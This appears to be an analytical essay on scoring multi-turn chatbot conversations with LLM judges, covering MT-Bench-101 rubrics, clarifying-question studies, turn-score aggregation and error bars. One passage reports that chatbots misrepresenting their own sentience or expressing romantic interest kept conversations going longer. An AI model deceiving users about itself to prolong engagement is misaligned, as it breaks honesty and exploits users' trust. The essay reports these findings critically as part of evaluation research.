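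The published maths example starts with a shelf that holds 6 different storybooks, 5 picture books and 7 popular science books. Sophie can choose one book in 18 ways. The user then asks how many ways there are to take two books of different types. The tested model multiplies all three numbers and answers 210, which is the number of ways to take three books, one of each type. For two books, the choices for each pair of types have to be added up:

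$$6 \times 5 + 6 \times 7 + 5 \times 7 = 30 + 42 + 35 = 107$$

As judge, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, correctly explained what 210 counts and called the model's reasoning "fundamentally flawed", but it still scored the reply 5. The rubric assigns 4–6 to partially correct answers with minor errors in the reasoning and 1–3 to incorrect answers, so the reply should have scored no higher than 3.

The 5 looks even stranger beside the 3 that GPT-4 gave in the general reasoning example. Box C is heavier than B, which is heavier than A. The user adds that F is heavier than B and G is heavier than F, and asks for the heaviest box. The model answers G, but there isn't enough information to know, because G and C haven't been compared. GPT-4 wrote that the reasoning was generally correct apart from the last step. So it gave the higher score to the reply whose reasoning it criticised more severely.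 The two tasks have separate rubrics, but their score bands are almost identical.

So a judge can have the right answer, find the mistake, explain it well and still ignore the score bands. A reference solution helps the judge find the mistake but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the bands. Checking only whether the judge's explanations make sense would not reveal this problem, because the explanation here is excellent.

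One example can't show how often this happens, whether GPT-4 generally scores wrong answers too high, or how judges from 2026 would score them. Another run might have produced a 3. Bai and colleagues also chose the example to illustrate a typical error by a tested model, so it isn't a random sample of the judge's scores. To measure the problem, an evaluator could collect replies with known wrong answers, grade each one several times and count how many scores are above 3.

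Preventing the problem is easier than measuring it. The judge can first answer a separate yes-or-no question: does the final answer match the reference? If it doesn't, a program caps the score at 3, however highly the judge rates the explanation and layout. Ye and colleagues similarly give the whole reply a zero if it recommends lilies. With the cap, the bookshelf reply could still get a point or two for clear working, but it could no longer get a 5.

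## Scoring interactivity

Interactivity is the hardest of the three abilities to score from a transcript, because the value of a question depends on what the user wanted and how they would have answered. MT-Bench-101 tests interactivity with two tasks, instruction clarification and proactive interaction.

### Two tasks with different purposes

In instruction clarification, the assistant should ask for whatever an unclear request leaves out, over several turns if necessary, and then give a detailed answer. In proactive interaction, it should respond to a statement with a question or comment that makes the user want to keep talking.

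The answer to "Can your father manage a few steps?" may change the Porto assistant's recommendation. Asking "Have the two of you travelled together before?" may start a pleasant conversation, but it won't help the daughter find a viewpoint. Serving her goal and keeping her engaged can conflict, because a good clarifying question often shortens a conversation by preventing a wrong answer, while a proactive remark is supposed to prolong it.

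The 2024 scores also suggest that the clarification and proactive interaction tasks measure different things, so a single average for interactivity would hide differences between them. Qwen-14B-Chat did much better than the smaller Qwen-7B-Chat on clarification (8.21 against 5.41) but slightly worse on proactive interaction (6.12 against 6.24). GPT-4 scored 9.00 on clarification and 6.64 on proactive interaction, though proactive interaction scores depend heavily on the judge.

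### The rubrics and the published cases

Under the clarification rubric, the judge assesses whether the request was unclear enough to need a question, whether the assistant asked a useful one, and whether its answer was accurate and detailed once the user had clarified the request. The rubric repeatedly calls clarifying questions "rhetorical questions", which is the wrong term because they need an answer, but a strong judge can probably infer the intended meaning.

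In the published example, a user wants book advice. The tested model offers a variety of options and recommends exploring different genres and authors, without asking what the user likes. GPT-4 gave this reply a 4, with the explanation that a question would have allowed a more personal suggestion. But the reply belongs in the 1–3 band because it asked no question, and the 4–6 band is for an assistant that recognises the need for a question but handles it poorly.

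GPT-4 also wrote that a varied list could be useful for such a broad request, which may have raised the score. This seems reasonable because many people can pick from a list more easily than they can describe their taste. A bad choice of book also does little harm, while a bad choice of viewpoint could waste an afternoon for the daughter and her father. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, recognizes that a model could guess or offer a range of options, but generally favors asking a question. It also deducts four of ten points if the model's questions miss the most critical unknown.

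For proactive interaction, the judge considers whether the assistant takes the initiative, encourages the user to say more, does so appropriately and responds to what the user has said. To earn a 10, it has to do this "without dominating the conversation", so Bai and colleagues tried to discourage forced questions. The lower bands describe an assistant that "occasionally" asks questions and the higher ones an assistant that does so "regularly", although the judge is told to grade only one reply. The criteria also don't cover conversations that have reached their natural end.

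Other rubrics differ in how well they account for messages that don't call for more conversation. *EthicMind* (2026) lets the judge answer "N/A" for such messages, such as a farewell. A prompt in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) has the judge rate proactivity from 0 to 100. It gives the top score to a chatbot that often takes the initiative and anticipates the user's needs, and it doesn't deduct points for needless questions.

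In the published example for proactive interaction, a user says the wind that day "nearly blew me away". The tested model replies as if it had been there too, describing how it struggled to walk straight while the wind whipped its hair. GPT-4 praised the description but gave the reply a 3 because it was a monologue that did nothing to start an exchange. The score fits the rubric, though a user could easily enjoy the reply and respond to it.

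GPT-4's evaluation didn't point out that a language model has no hair. The rubric doesn't cover honesty, so the same invented story followed by a friendly question might have scored well. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs it studied, messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. The wind story is harmless by comparison, and these are correlations, but they show that a conversation can continue for bad reasons.

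### Questions nobody needed

GPT-4 wrote every clarification dialogue to begin with an unclear request, so the benchmark can't test whether a model also questions users whose requests are clear from the start. It can only detect a model that keeps asking after the user has supplied the missing details. Under the rubric, the judge shouldn't penalise a model for leaving out an unnecessary question, but none of the score bands covers a model that asks one.

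*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to collaborate with users on coding, then tested it on reading-comprehension questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The model was supposed to ask about the ambiguous questions and answer the clear ones.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
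| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The training greatly improved the model's results on ambiguous questions, but it also nearly tripled how often the model asked for clarification needlessly. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the trained model had the highest accuracy when ambiguous and clear questions counted equally, at 62.6 per cent against GPT-4o's 55.5. If only one question in ten were ambiguous, GPT-4o would make the right choice 87.6 per cent of the time and the trained model 70.4 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs both clear and ambiguous questions, and some idea of how common each is.

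With a golden context, the tested model's questions also go unanswered because the user's messages are scripted. If the model asks the daughter about her budget and her next message is about steps, the judge has to guess whether knowing the budget would have helped, and can't use the rest of the dialogue to check that guess.

### Whether current models ask when they should

Most recent evidence suggests that models ask too few clarifying questions by default. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found this across ten models and 6,120 multi-turn interactions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent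 of the ambiguous ones. When answering the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. This is partly right, but most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their apparent skill came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The prompt also told them to answer the question, which probably discouraged them from asking for clarification.

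Telling a model to ask questions can replace one problem with another. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) paired each unclear request with a hidden list of one user's preferences. If a request mentioned senior staff, for instance, the list might specify that "senior" meant age, not job title. A simulated user revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or assumed something different. It answered any other question by telling the model to use its best judgment.

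The researchers counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. Irrelevant questions counted for less early on, when the model had little information about what the user wanted. For example, if a request had two possible interpretations, an irrelevant question counted half before the user settled the ambiguity and fully afterwards. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 with no special instruction, with an instruction to ask when a request was ambiguous, and with a longer prompt that the researchers refined using examples of these faults.

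| Type of request | Instruction | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations with none of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| | Ask when ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| | Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Database queries | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
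| | Ask when ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| | Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| | Ask when ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| | Refined prompt | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

The simple instruction reduced wrong assumptions on all three benchmarks, but it produced more faultless conversations only for charts. The refined prompt did best on all three, but the researchers developed it on conversations from these benchmarks, so it may work less well elsewhere. Some of the "irrelevant" questions were probably sensible, because a question counts as irrelevant if this particular user doesn't care about the answer, which the model often can't predict before asking.

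Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested models as agents that write software and query databases. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for help. If $R$ is the share of these gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and $P$ is the share of its questions that concern a gap, its score is

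$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall $R$ of 80 per cent and a precision $P$ of 8 per cent. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent, so it gains little from asking about everything.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information. When it had to ask for what was missing, it completed 39.3 per cent, the best result of the four models. It resolved 61.2 per cent of the gaps, and 54.3 per cent of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4's questions were just as relevant, but it resolved only 22.7 per cent of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59.2 per cent, but only 35.6 per cent of its questions were relevant. On the software tasks, no model completed more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask.

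Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could almost never complete by guessing, so these figures exaggerate how often failing to ask a question ruins ordinary work. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent started working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task descriptions but not inspect the databases, it resolved only 11 per cent of the gaps. A test that puts every ambiguity in the user's first message would miss this difficulty.

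Models also differ in how often and when they ask questions. In 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its work, by which time it may have built a good deal on a wrong assumption. These models predate the autumn 2026 releases, so current rates may differ.

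### Whether judges and people agree on when to ask

Judges are fairly good at recognising when a reply contains a clarifying question. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about images, two people and a judge labelled 100 replies from each of two datasets. The judge agreed with each person on 89 to 91 per cent of the labels, with kappa values from 0.76 to 0.80. The labels covered only what each reply did, not whether it should have done it.

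Two other studies come closer to measuring the value of a question. In *CLAIM* (2026), GPT-5, three experts and a group of general users compared a model trained to ask clarifying questions with several others. All three mostly preferred the trained model, with more ties against stronger competitors, but they may not have preferred the same replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared the judge's verdicts with people's on individual pairs of final answers, produced by two questioning strategies. People saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, the judge agreed with them 41 times, or 72 per cent, with a margin of error from 59 to 82 per cent.

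There is decent evidence that judges can detect questions, but weaker evidence that they can identify which ones led to a better answer. None of the three studies compares judges with people on whether a question was needed, and weaker judges sometimes fail to detect that a needed question is missing. An evaluator could test this by stopping a sample of conversations just before the assistant's reply and having people and the judge independently label whether the assistant should ask a question, answer or do both.

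Human behavior isn't a reliable standard either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a building task seldom asked directly about ambiguous wording, although they sometimes had to clarify things later because of it. A language model asked about the same wording immediately. Whether that was better depends on how much harm an interruption does compared with a mistake.

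### How much initiative people want

People want different amounts of initiative from an assistant, so even a perfect judge couldn't give every reply one correct score for it. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a study in which 16 people explored data dashboards with an assistant called SpotMe. They could let it offer help unprompted, make it ask first, or keep it silent until they spoke to it. One participant chose silence as the default. Another wanted help with unfamiliar topics but preferred SpotMe to ask first when they felt confident or wanted to think for themselves.

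The same reply could therefore deserve an 8 from one user and a 3 from another, or from the same user a week later. According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), repeated mismatches reduce trust and can lead people to ignore suggestions or switch off proactive features. An evaluator can partly address this by stating the user's preference in the dialogue and in the judge's prompt. If the daughter in Porto has asked for a finished plan with as few questions as possible, the judge can score the assistant against that request.

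### Judging interactivity alongside results

Wu and colleagues measured interactivity in three ways: with a judge, by the results of simulated conversations, and in a study with people. They trained their model on a reward for the whole conversation $t$, given the user's goal $g$:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq R_{\text{ext}}(t,g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

$R_{\text{ext}}$ measures success at the task. The middle term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how severely. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as interactivity. To score a reply, the researchers simulated how the conversation might continue and averaged the reward, so a clarifying question could score well if it led to a better answer two turns later.

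GPT-4o-mini simulated users who wanted to write a document, get code working or solve a maths problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged interactivity, which the table shows on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell gives task success first, then interactivity. Task success is measured by similarity to an original article (BLEU) for documents, working code for coding and correct answers for maths. PPO and online DPO are two methods of training on the reward.

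| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | Trained with PPO | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 32.2 / 46.0 | 35.0 / 62.0 | 38.5 / 78.0 | 36.8 / 92.0 |
| Code | 9.3 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 33.7 | 14.0 / 40.7 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| Maths | 11.0 / 44.0 | 12.5 / 46.0 | 13.0 / 52.0 | 16.5 / 60.0 |

Training improved both measures, but by different amounts. On documents, online DPO doubled interactivity while BLEU rose by only 4.6 points. The version rated most interactive wasn't the most successful on documents or code. Since the reward included a judge's rating of interactivity, a higher rating mainly shows that the training worked as intended. BLEU is also a poor measure of quality in open-ended writing.

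The study with people is therefore more convincing. In it, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. It cut time by 15.6 per cent compared with the model prompted to ask questions. By these figures, people spent about 6 per cent longer with the prompted model than with the original, although the judge had rated the prompted model more interactive than the original in the simulated document task.

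Participants' comments help explain this. One complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Another said the trained model's questions made them think of things they hadn't considered, though it also sometimes asked people to repeat themselves. The judge's rating and the time people spent are both useful. A developer with only the rating would have thought the prompt was a clear improvement.

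### Games that require an exchange of information

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) avoids both judges and simulated users by having two models play games that they can win only by sharing information. In one game, the first player describes a photograph and the second has to find it among six. In another, each player sees a position from the same chess game, and they have to work out which position came first. Their answer is either right or wrong, regardless of how friendly or inquisitive the conversation was.

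Each player had 128 tokens, divided equally over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, where a turn is one message by either player. Players can break any two-message conversation into shorter messages, so extra turns shouldn't hurt them in principle. Good players should benefit, because they can ask about whatever is still unclear. Five models played 1,000 examples of each of five games.

Most results stayed flat or got worse as the number of turns increased. When the players each saw one of two images and had to answer a question about both, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 61.5 per cent with two turns to 58.8 per cent with 16. Without reasoning, it improved from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent. In the games where players had to find the right image, every model did worse with more turns, mainly because the players stopped too soon. With photographs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four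 of the 16 available turns on average. Laban and Hayashi's models answered too early in much the same way.

When models had to find the one person listed in both players' databases, they did improve with more turns, but they mostly guessed one name after another. With 16 turns, a program that proposed names at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. The transcripts are full of questions like "Do you know anyone who works at Apple?", and a judge using the proactive-interaction rubric might well reward such questions.

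The wording of a conversation could also lead a judge to think the models were more compliant in their decisions than they were. An LLM judge found many apologies and much uncritical agreement in the transcripts, but when one chess player proposed an answer, the other accepted correct proposals far more often than incorrect ones.

People had earlier found the right photograph in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, using about 60 words between them. The comparison is rough because they spoke instead of writing, had no limit on turns and chose from more photographs. The games also leave out much of what makes users difficult, since both players know the goal and cooperate fully. A high score would show that a model can exchange information efficiently, but not that it can help someone who isn't sure what they want.

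### What a transcript leaves out

*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) argues that judges and overall scores give only a partial view of an interaction, because its quality depends on context, the user's goals and how the exchange develops. In the paper's example, a beginner's code won't play a sound. One assistant explains that variables must be consistent, while the other tells the beginner to check that the sound has the same name in both places. When the beginner still doesn't understand, the first assistant repeats the principle and the second explains the repair step by step. The paper says that a judge may rate both assistants as generally correct.

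They didn't test this with a judge, and the example doesn't quite support their argument. The beginner says "I do not understand how to fix it", so the transcript contains everything a judge needs to prefer the second assistant. A rubric that covers helping the user after a failed explanation, as Ding and Tan propose, might be enough.

Their argument is stronger when the missing information isn't in the transcript at all. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) treats the user's goal as hidden, so an evaluator has to infer it. Suppose the daughter replies "Thanks, that's great" and leaves. She may have found the viewpoint she needed, or she may have given up and decided to phone the tourist office. The transcript would be the same in both cases, so no judge could tell which had happened.

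Outcome measures can supply some of the missing information. An evaluator can run the beginner's code or check whether the daughter found somewhere her father could go. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people who used an assistant trained to clarify answered fewer questions, wrote longer responses and got better results. An evaluator who scored interactivity by counting questions would have rated that assistant lower.

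A conversation can be tedious even when its outcome is good. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-5.4's conversations averaged 1.9 turns with no special instruction and 4.2 when it was told to ask about ambiguities, while its final accuracy on general knowledge fell from 63.5 to 59.8 per cent. Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who received clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but warns that they may also examine the answer less carefully. After a thoughtful question about steps, for example, the daughter might not think to check whether the lift is working.

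When an assistant asks clarifying questions, an evaluator can combine the result with the time and number of questions it took, and use an LLM judge to find where the conversation went wrong. Proactive interaction is harder to score because a casual chat, such as one about the wind, has no task to complete. The length of the chat is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of its value. It would be better to ask participants whether they were glad the assistant kept the conversation going.

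## Combining turn scores and comparing models

Suppose a judge gives the four replies in a dialogue 9, 9, 3 and 9. The mean is 7.5 and the minimum is 3, so whether the dialogue counts as fairly good or as a failure depends on which one is used. Bai and colleagues use the minimum as the dialogue's score. They average the dialogue scores within each of the thirteen tasks, then average the task scores to get one number per model.

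### The case for and against the minimum rule

Bai and colleagues argue that one failed reply can spoil a conversation whose turns depend on each other. If the 3 went to the reply that sent the daughter and her father up the Clérigos Tower, good advice about trams and restaurants doesn't make up for it. Taking the minimum also stops a model from offsetting a bad first turn by copying the supplied replies later, and it brought GPT-4's scores closer to human experts' on a small sample. *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of casual dialogue, also found the minimum more representative of a dialogue's quality than the mean. But most of its dialogues then scored 2, which makes them hard to tell apart.

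The minimum also ignores every score except the lowest. It treats 9, 9, 3, 9 the same as 3, 3, 3, 3 and ranks both below 4, 4, 4, 4, although most people would probably prefer the first conversation to the last. Turns also don't always depend on each other. In a topic-shift dialogue that moves from a film to breakfast and back, a poor breakfast suggestion doesn't harm the discussion of the film.

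Golden context further weakens the argument for using the minimum. When a model scores 3 on its third reply, the script replaces that reply before the fourth turn, so the bad reply can't harm later ones. Using the minimum assumes harm that the test never measures. The mean has a similar problem, because it gives full credit for a fourth reply that the model might not have managed after its own bad third one.

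Studies of how people rate conversations don't settle how to combine turn scores. In *Predictive Engagement* (2019), the mean rating of individual messages had a correlation of 0.85 with the rating of the whole conversation, and the minimum and maximum correlated less strongly. But the raters were judging how engaging the messages were, and a dull message does less damage than a wrong one. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the mean of turn ratings matched the overall ratings of outside observers reasonably well, but not those of the participants.

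Some turns may also matter more than others. The 2021 study found that later turns had more effect on the overall rating. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) instead gives early turns more weight, citing research that found they shape people's impressions most. It also reports an unweighted score, which is sensible given this disagreement.

The rule for combining scores can change the results greatly. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs several dialogue benchmarks in one format, compared rules on Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns. When scores were averaged both within and across turns, Qwen3-Max scored 81.73 per cent and GLM-5 scored 52.63. When only the worst instruction in the worst turn counted, they fell to 47.50 and 7.13. Most models kept roughly the same rank, but GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B changed order. GPT-5.4 led by half a point under the toolkit's standard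 rule, which averages within turns and takes the minimum across them, but trailed by 0.4 points under the worst-instruction rule.

An evaluator can easily report both the mean and the minimum turn score, since they come from the same judgements. A large gap between them suggests occasional failures, while a low mean with a small gap suggests general weakness.

### How judge noise lowers the minimum

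The minimum rule also lowers scores more in tasks with more scored turns. Suppose every reply in a dialogue deserves the same score $q$, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each score. On average, the mean of the turn scores is then correct, but the minimum is too low because it is the score with the most negative error.

For two scores $X_1$ and $X_2$, the minimum is their mean minus half the distance between them:

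$$\min(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} - \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}$$

The first term is $q$ on average. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, and the average size of a normal variable like this is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. Therefore

$$E[\min(X_1, X_2)] = q - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx q - 0.56s$$

With three scores, take the minimum of each of the three possible pairs and add them up. The lowest score is the minimum of two pairs, and the middle score is the minimum of the remaining one. The middle score is $q$ on average, so

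$$3\Big(q - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big) = 2\,E[\min] + q \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[\min] = q - \frac{3s}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx q - 0.85s$$

For four scores, a numerical calculation gives $q - 1.03s$. The table sorts the thirteen tasks by average number of scored turns, which excludes the first turn in the six tasks where Bai and colleagues don't score it.

| Scored turns | Expected drop | Tasks with about this many scored turns |
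|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Self-correction, self-affirmation |
| 2 | 0.56s | Content rephrasing (1.9), format rephrasing (1.7), mathematical reasoning (2.1), content confusion (2.4) |
| 3 | 0.85s | Context memory (3.0), anaphora resolution (2.7), topic shift (3.0), general reasoning (3.1), instruction clarification (2.8) |
| 4 | 1.03s | Separate input (4.2), proactive interaction (4.1) |

If $s$ is one point, a model whose replies all deserve an 8 would average 8 on self-correction and about 7 on separate input. It would look worse at handling separate input only because the judge had more chances to give it a low score. Bai and colleagues don't report $s$, so nobody can correct the published scores precisely.

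The calculation is only a rough guide, partly because the scale stops at 10. Suppose a judge gives perfect replies a 10 nine times out of ten and a 9 otherwise. A single score then averages 9.90 and the minimum of four averages 9.66, a drop of 0.24, while the normal model predicts 0.31. If the judge gives every reply a 10, there is no drop. Scores do bunch up near the top of the scale. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a study of summaries, a judge's average scores for avoiding invented facts ranged from 9.95 to 10.00 across 90 combinations of model, dataset and language.

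Errors within a dialogue are also unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads the first message may score every reply too low, which lowers the mean and the minimum equally. If the errors on any two turns have a correlation of $\rho$, the extra drop in the minimum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the drop for four turns is 0.73$s$ instead of 1.03$s$.

An evaluator can reduce the drop by grading each turn several times and averaging the grades before taking the minimum. Four independent gradings halve the noise, and therefore the drop, but require four times as many judge calls. Even with a perfect judge, the tasks would be unequal because longer dialogues contain more chances to fail. A model that fails 10 per cent of turns at random will fail 10 per cent of one-turn tests and 34 per cent of four-turn tests. The higher rate may describe long conversations fairly, but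 it does not show whether self-correction is easier than separate input.

### What the 2024 scores showed

The 21 models in the 2024 ranking are long out of date, but their scores (out of ten) show how easily an average can mislead. The table gives scores for the best four models and the weakest, and the mean for the 18 models whose task scores Bai and colleagues list. They tested the other three, which are variants, separately to study preference training.

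| Model | Overall | Perceptivity | Adaptability | Adaptability without the reasoning tasks | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.86 | 9.45 | 8.72 | 9.50 | 7.82 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 8.10 | 8.77 | 7.75 | 9.13 | 7.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.99 | 8.73 | 7.55 | 8.87 | 7.45 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 7.82 | 8.89 | 7.16 | 8.72 | 7.17 |
| UltraLM-13B | 4.61 | 6.10 | 3.53 | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| Mean of 18 models | 6.92 | 7.86 | 6.50 | 7.93 | 5.87 |

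The ability scores here are averages of the models' task scores. Bai and colleagues also report a row of task averages, but for topic shift, content confusion and the two reasoning tasks, it doesn't match the averages of the scores above it. For mathematical reasoning, the row lists 3.61, while the 18 scores average 3.01. Using that row would make the gap between perceptivity and adaptability look about 0.4 points smaller.

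The models' low average for adaptability comes from poor performance on maths and logic puzzles, which are classed under adaptability. Without mathematical and general reasoning, the average rises from 6.50 to 7.93, slightly above perceptivity. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that adaptability and interactivity are the main weaknesses of language models is therefore misleading about adaptability. A developer who responded by training a model to accept revisions more gracefully would not address the cause of the low score.

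The near tie between perceptivity and the rest of adaptability isn't reliable either. The four remaining adaptability tasks have one or two scored turns, while most perceptivity tasks have about three. If judge noise has a standard deviation of one point, the minimum rule lowers the perceptivity score by roughly 0.8 points and the score for these four tasks by roughly 0.2. Correcting for this would put perceptivity ahead again.

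The low average for interactivity is weak evidence that models were worse at interacting than at remembering. The rubric for proactive interaction may be stricter than the others, and scores on that task depend heavily on the judge. Noise can't explain the low average, though, because the interactivity tasks have only slightly more scored turns than the perceptivity tasks.

Scores also changed during a dialogue. In topic shift and content confusion, they dropped from the first turn to the second, where the interference begins. In context memory, anaphora resolution and both kinds of rephrasing, they fell after the first scored turn. Bai and colleagues suggest that models were forgetting or misunderstanding earlier turns. Forgetting seems unlikely in dialogues of around 200 to 300 words, and the later requests may have been harder. Scores rose in some tasks, such as separate input and mathematical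 reasoning, probably mostly because models copied from the golden context.

The first turn of a topic-shift dialogue contains no shift, but it still counts under the minimum rule, so a model that handles the shift perfectly can get a low score for a poor opening answer. Evaluators who want to measure the response to interference should leave that turn out, as Bai and colleagues do in six other tasks.

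### The small effect of preference training

Developers often train a chat model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which of two replies is better, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). Bai and colleagues compared three models before and after preference training. InternLM2-Chat-7B's score rose from 6.69 to 6.85 and InternLM2-Chat-20B's from 6.95 to 7.05, while Mistral-7B's fell from 6.95 to 6.89.

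They blame the preference data, which came mostly from single exchanges. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model on multi-turn preferences to check. They also give no margins of error, so the three changes could all be noise. A comparison like the one in *TurnWise* would show whether preference training helps more with single questions than with conversation.

Later results suggest that the choice of training dialogues can matter a great deal. *ConsistentChat* (2025) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several sets of conversations. The model's average multi-turn score on MT-Eval ranged from 5.74 to 8.38, depending on the set. But its scores on the equivalent single questions ranged from 5.61 to 8.07, so most of the difference was in general quality. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what preference training on whole conversations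 would do.

### Putting a margin of error on a comparison

A benchmark contains only a sample of the conversations people might have. Another sample would give slightly different scores, and an evaluator has to estimate by how much. The usual estimate is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. This formula assumes that the scores are independent, but scores for turns in the same dialogue aren't. If a model misunderstands the first message, several of its later replies may also be worse.

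Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much the standard error can change when the analysis accounts for questions that come in groups. In the reading test DROP, many questions refer to the same passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, it changed the standard error by only 10 per cent. The size of the correction depends on how strongly scores within a group are correlated.

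The correction is likely to be smaller for dialogues than for DROP because a dialogue has fewer turns than a DROP passage has questions. MT-Bench-101 has 3,615 scored turns in 1,388 dialogues, an average of 2.6. If every dialogue had the same number of turns and all the turns in a dialogue got the same score, treating turns as independent would make the standard error about 1.6 times too small. Under the minimum rule each dialogue has only one score, so the problem arises mainly when evaluators average over turns.

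A bootstrap works with either rule. The evaluator draws new samples from the existing dialogues and sees how much the result varies:

1. Within each task, draw dialogues at random until there are as many as in the original, allowing repeats. Keep all the turns of a dialogue together.
2. Calculate both models' overall scores on the same drawn dialogues, using the chosen rule for combining turns.
3. Subtract one score from the other, and repeat the whole procedure at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the confidence interval.

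Using the same dialogues for both models matters because some dialogues are hard for every model. A draw with many hard dialogues lowers both scores and leaves the difference much the same. If the two models' scores have standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ and a correlation of $r$, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

In *UniDial-EvalKit*, Qwen3-Max scored 93.62 out of 100 on MT-Bench-101 under the minimum rule (interval 92.96 to 94.30), and Gemma-4-31B scored 92.62 (interval 91.95 to 93.30). The margin of error for the difference of 1.00 is about 0.95 if the two models' scores are uncorrelated, and about 0.67 if their correlation is 0.5. Qwen3-Max therefore probably did better according to this judge, even though the intervals overlap. The toolkit resampled whole dialogues, as it should, but it reports an interval for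 each model instead of one for each difference.

Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. Twenty-one models form 210 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about ten pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally good. Testing every pair on each of the thirteen tasks raises the number of comparisons to 2,730. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for multiple comparisons by counting every pair, not only the pairs someone chose to report.

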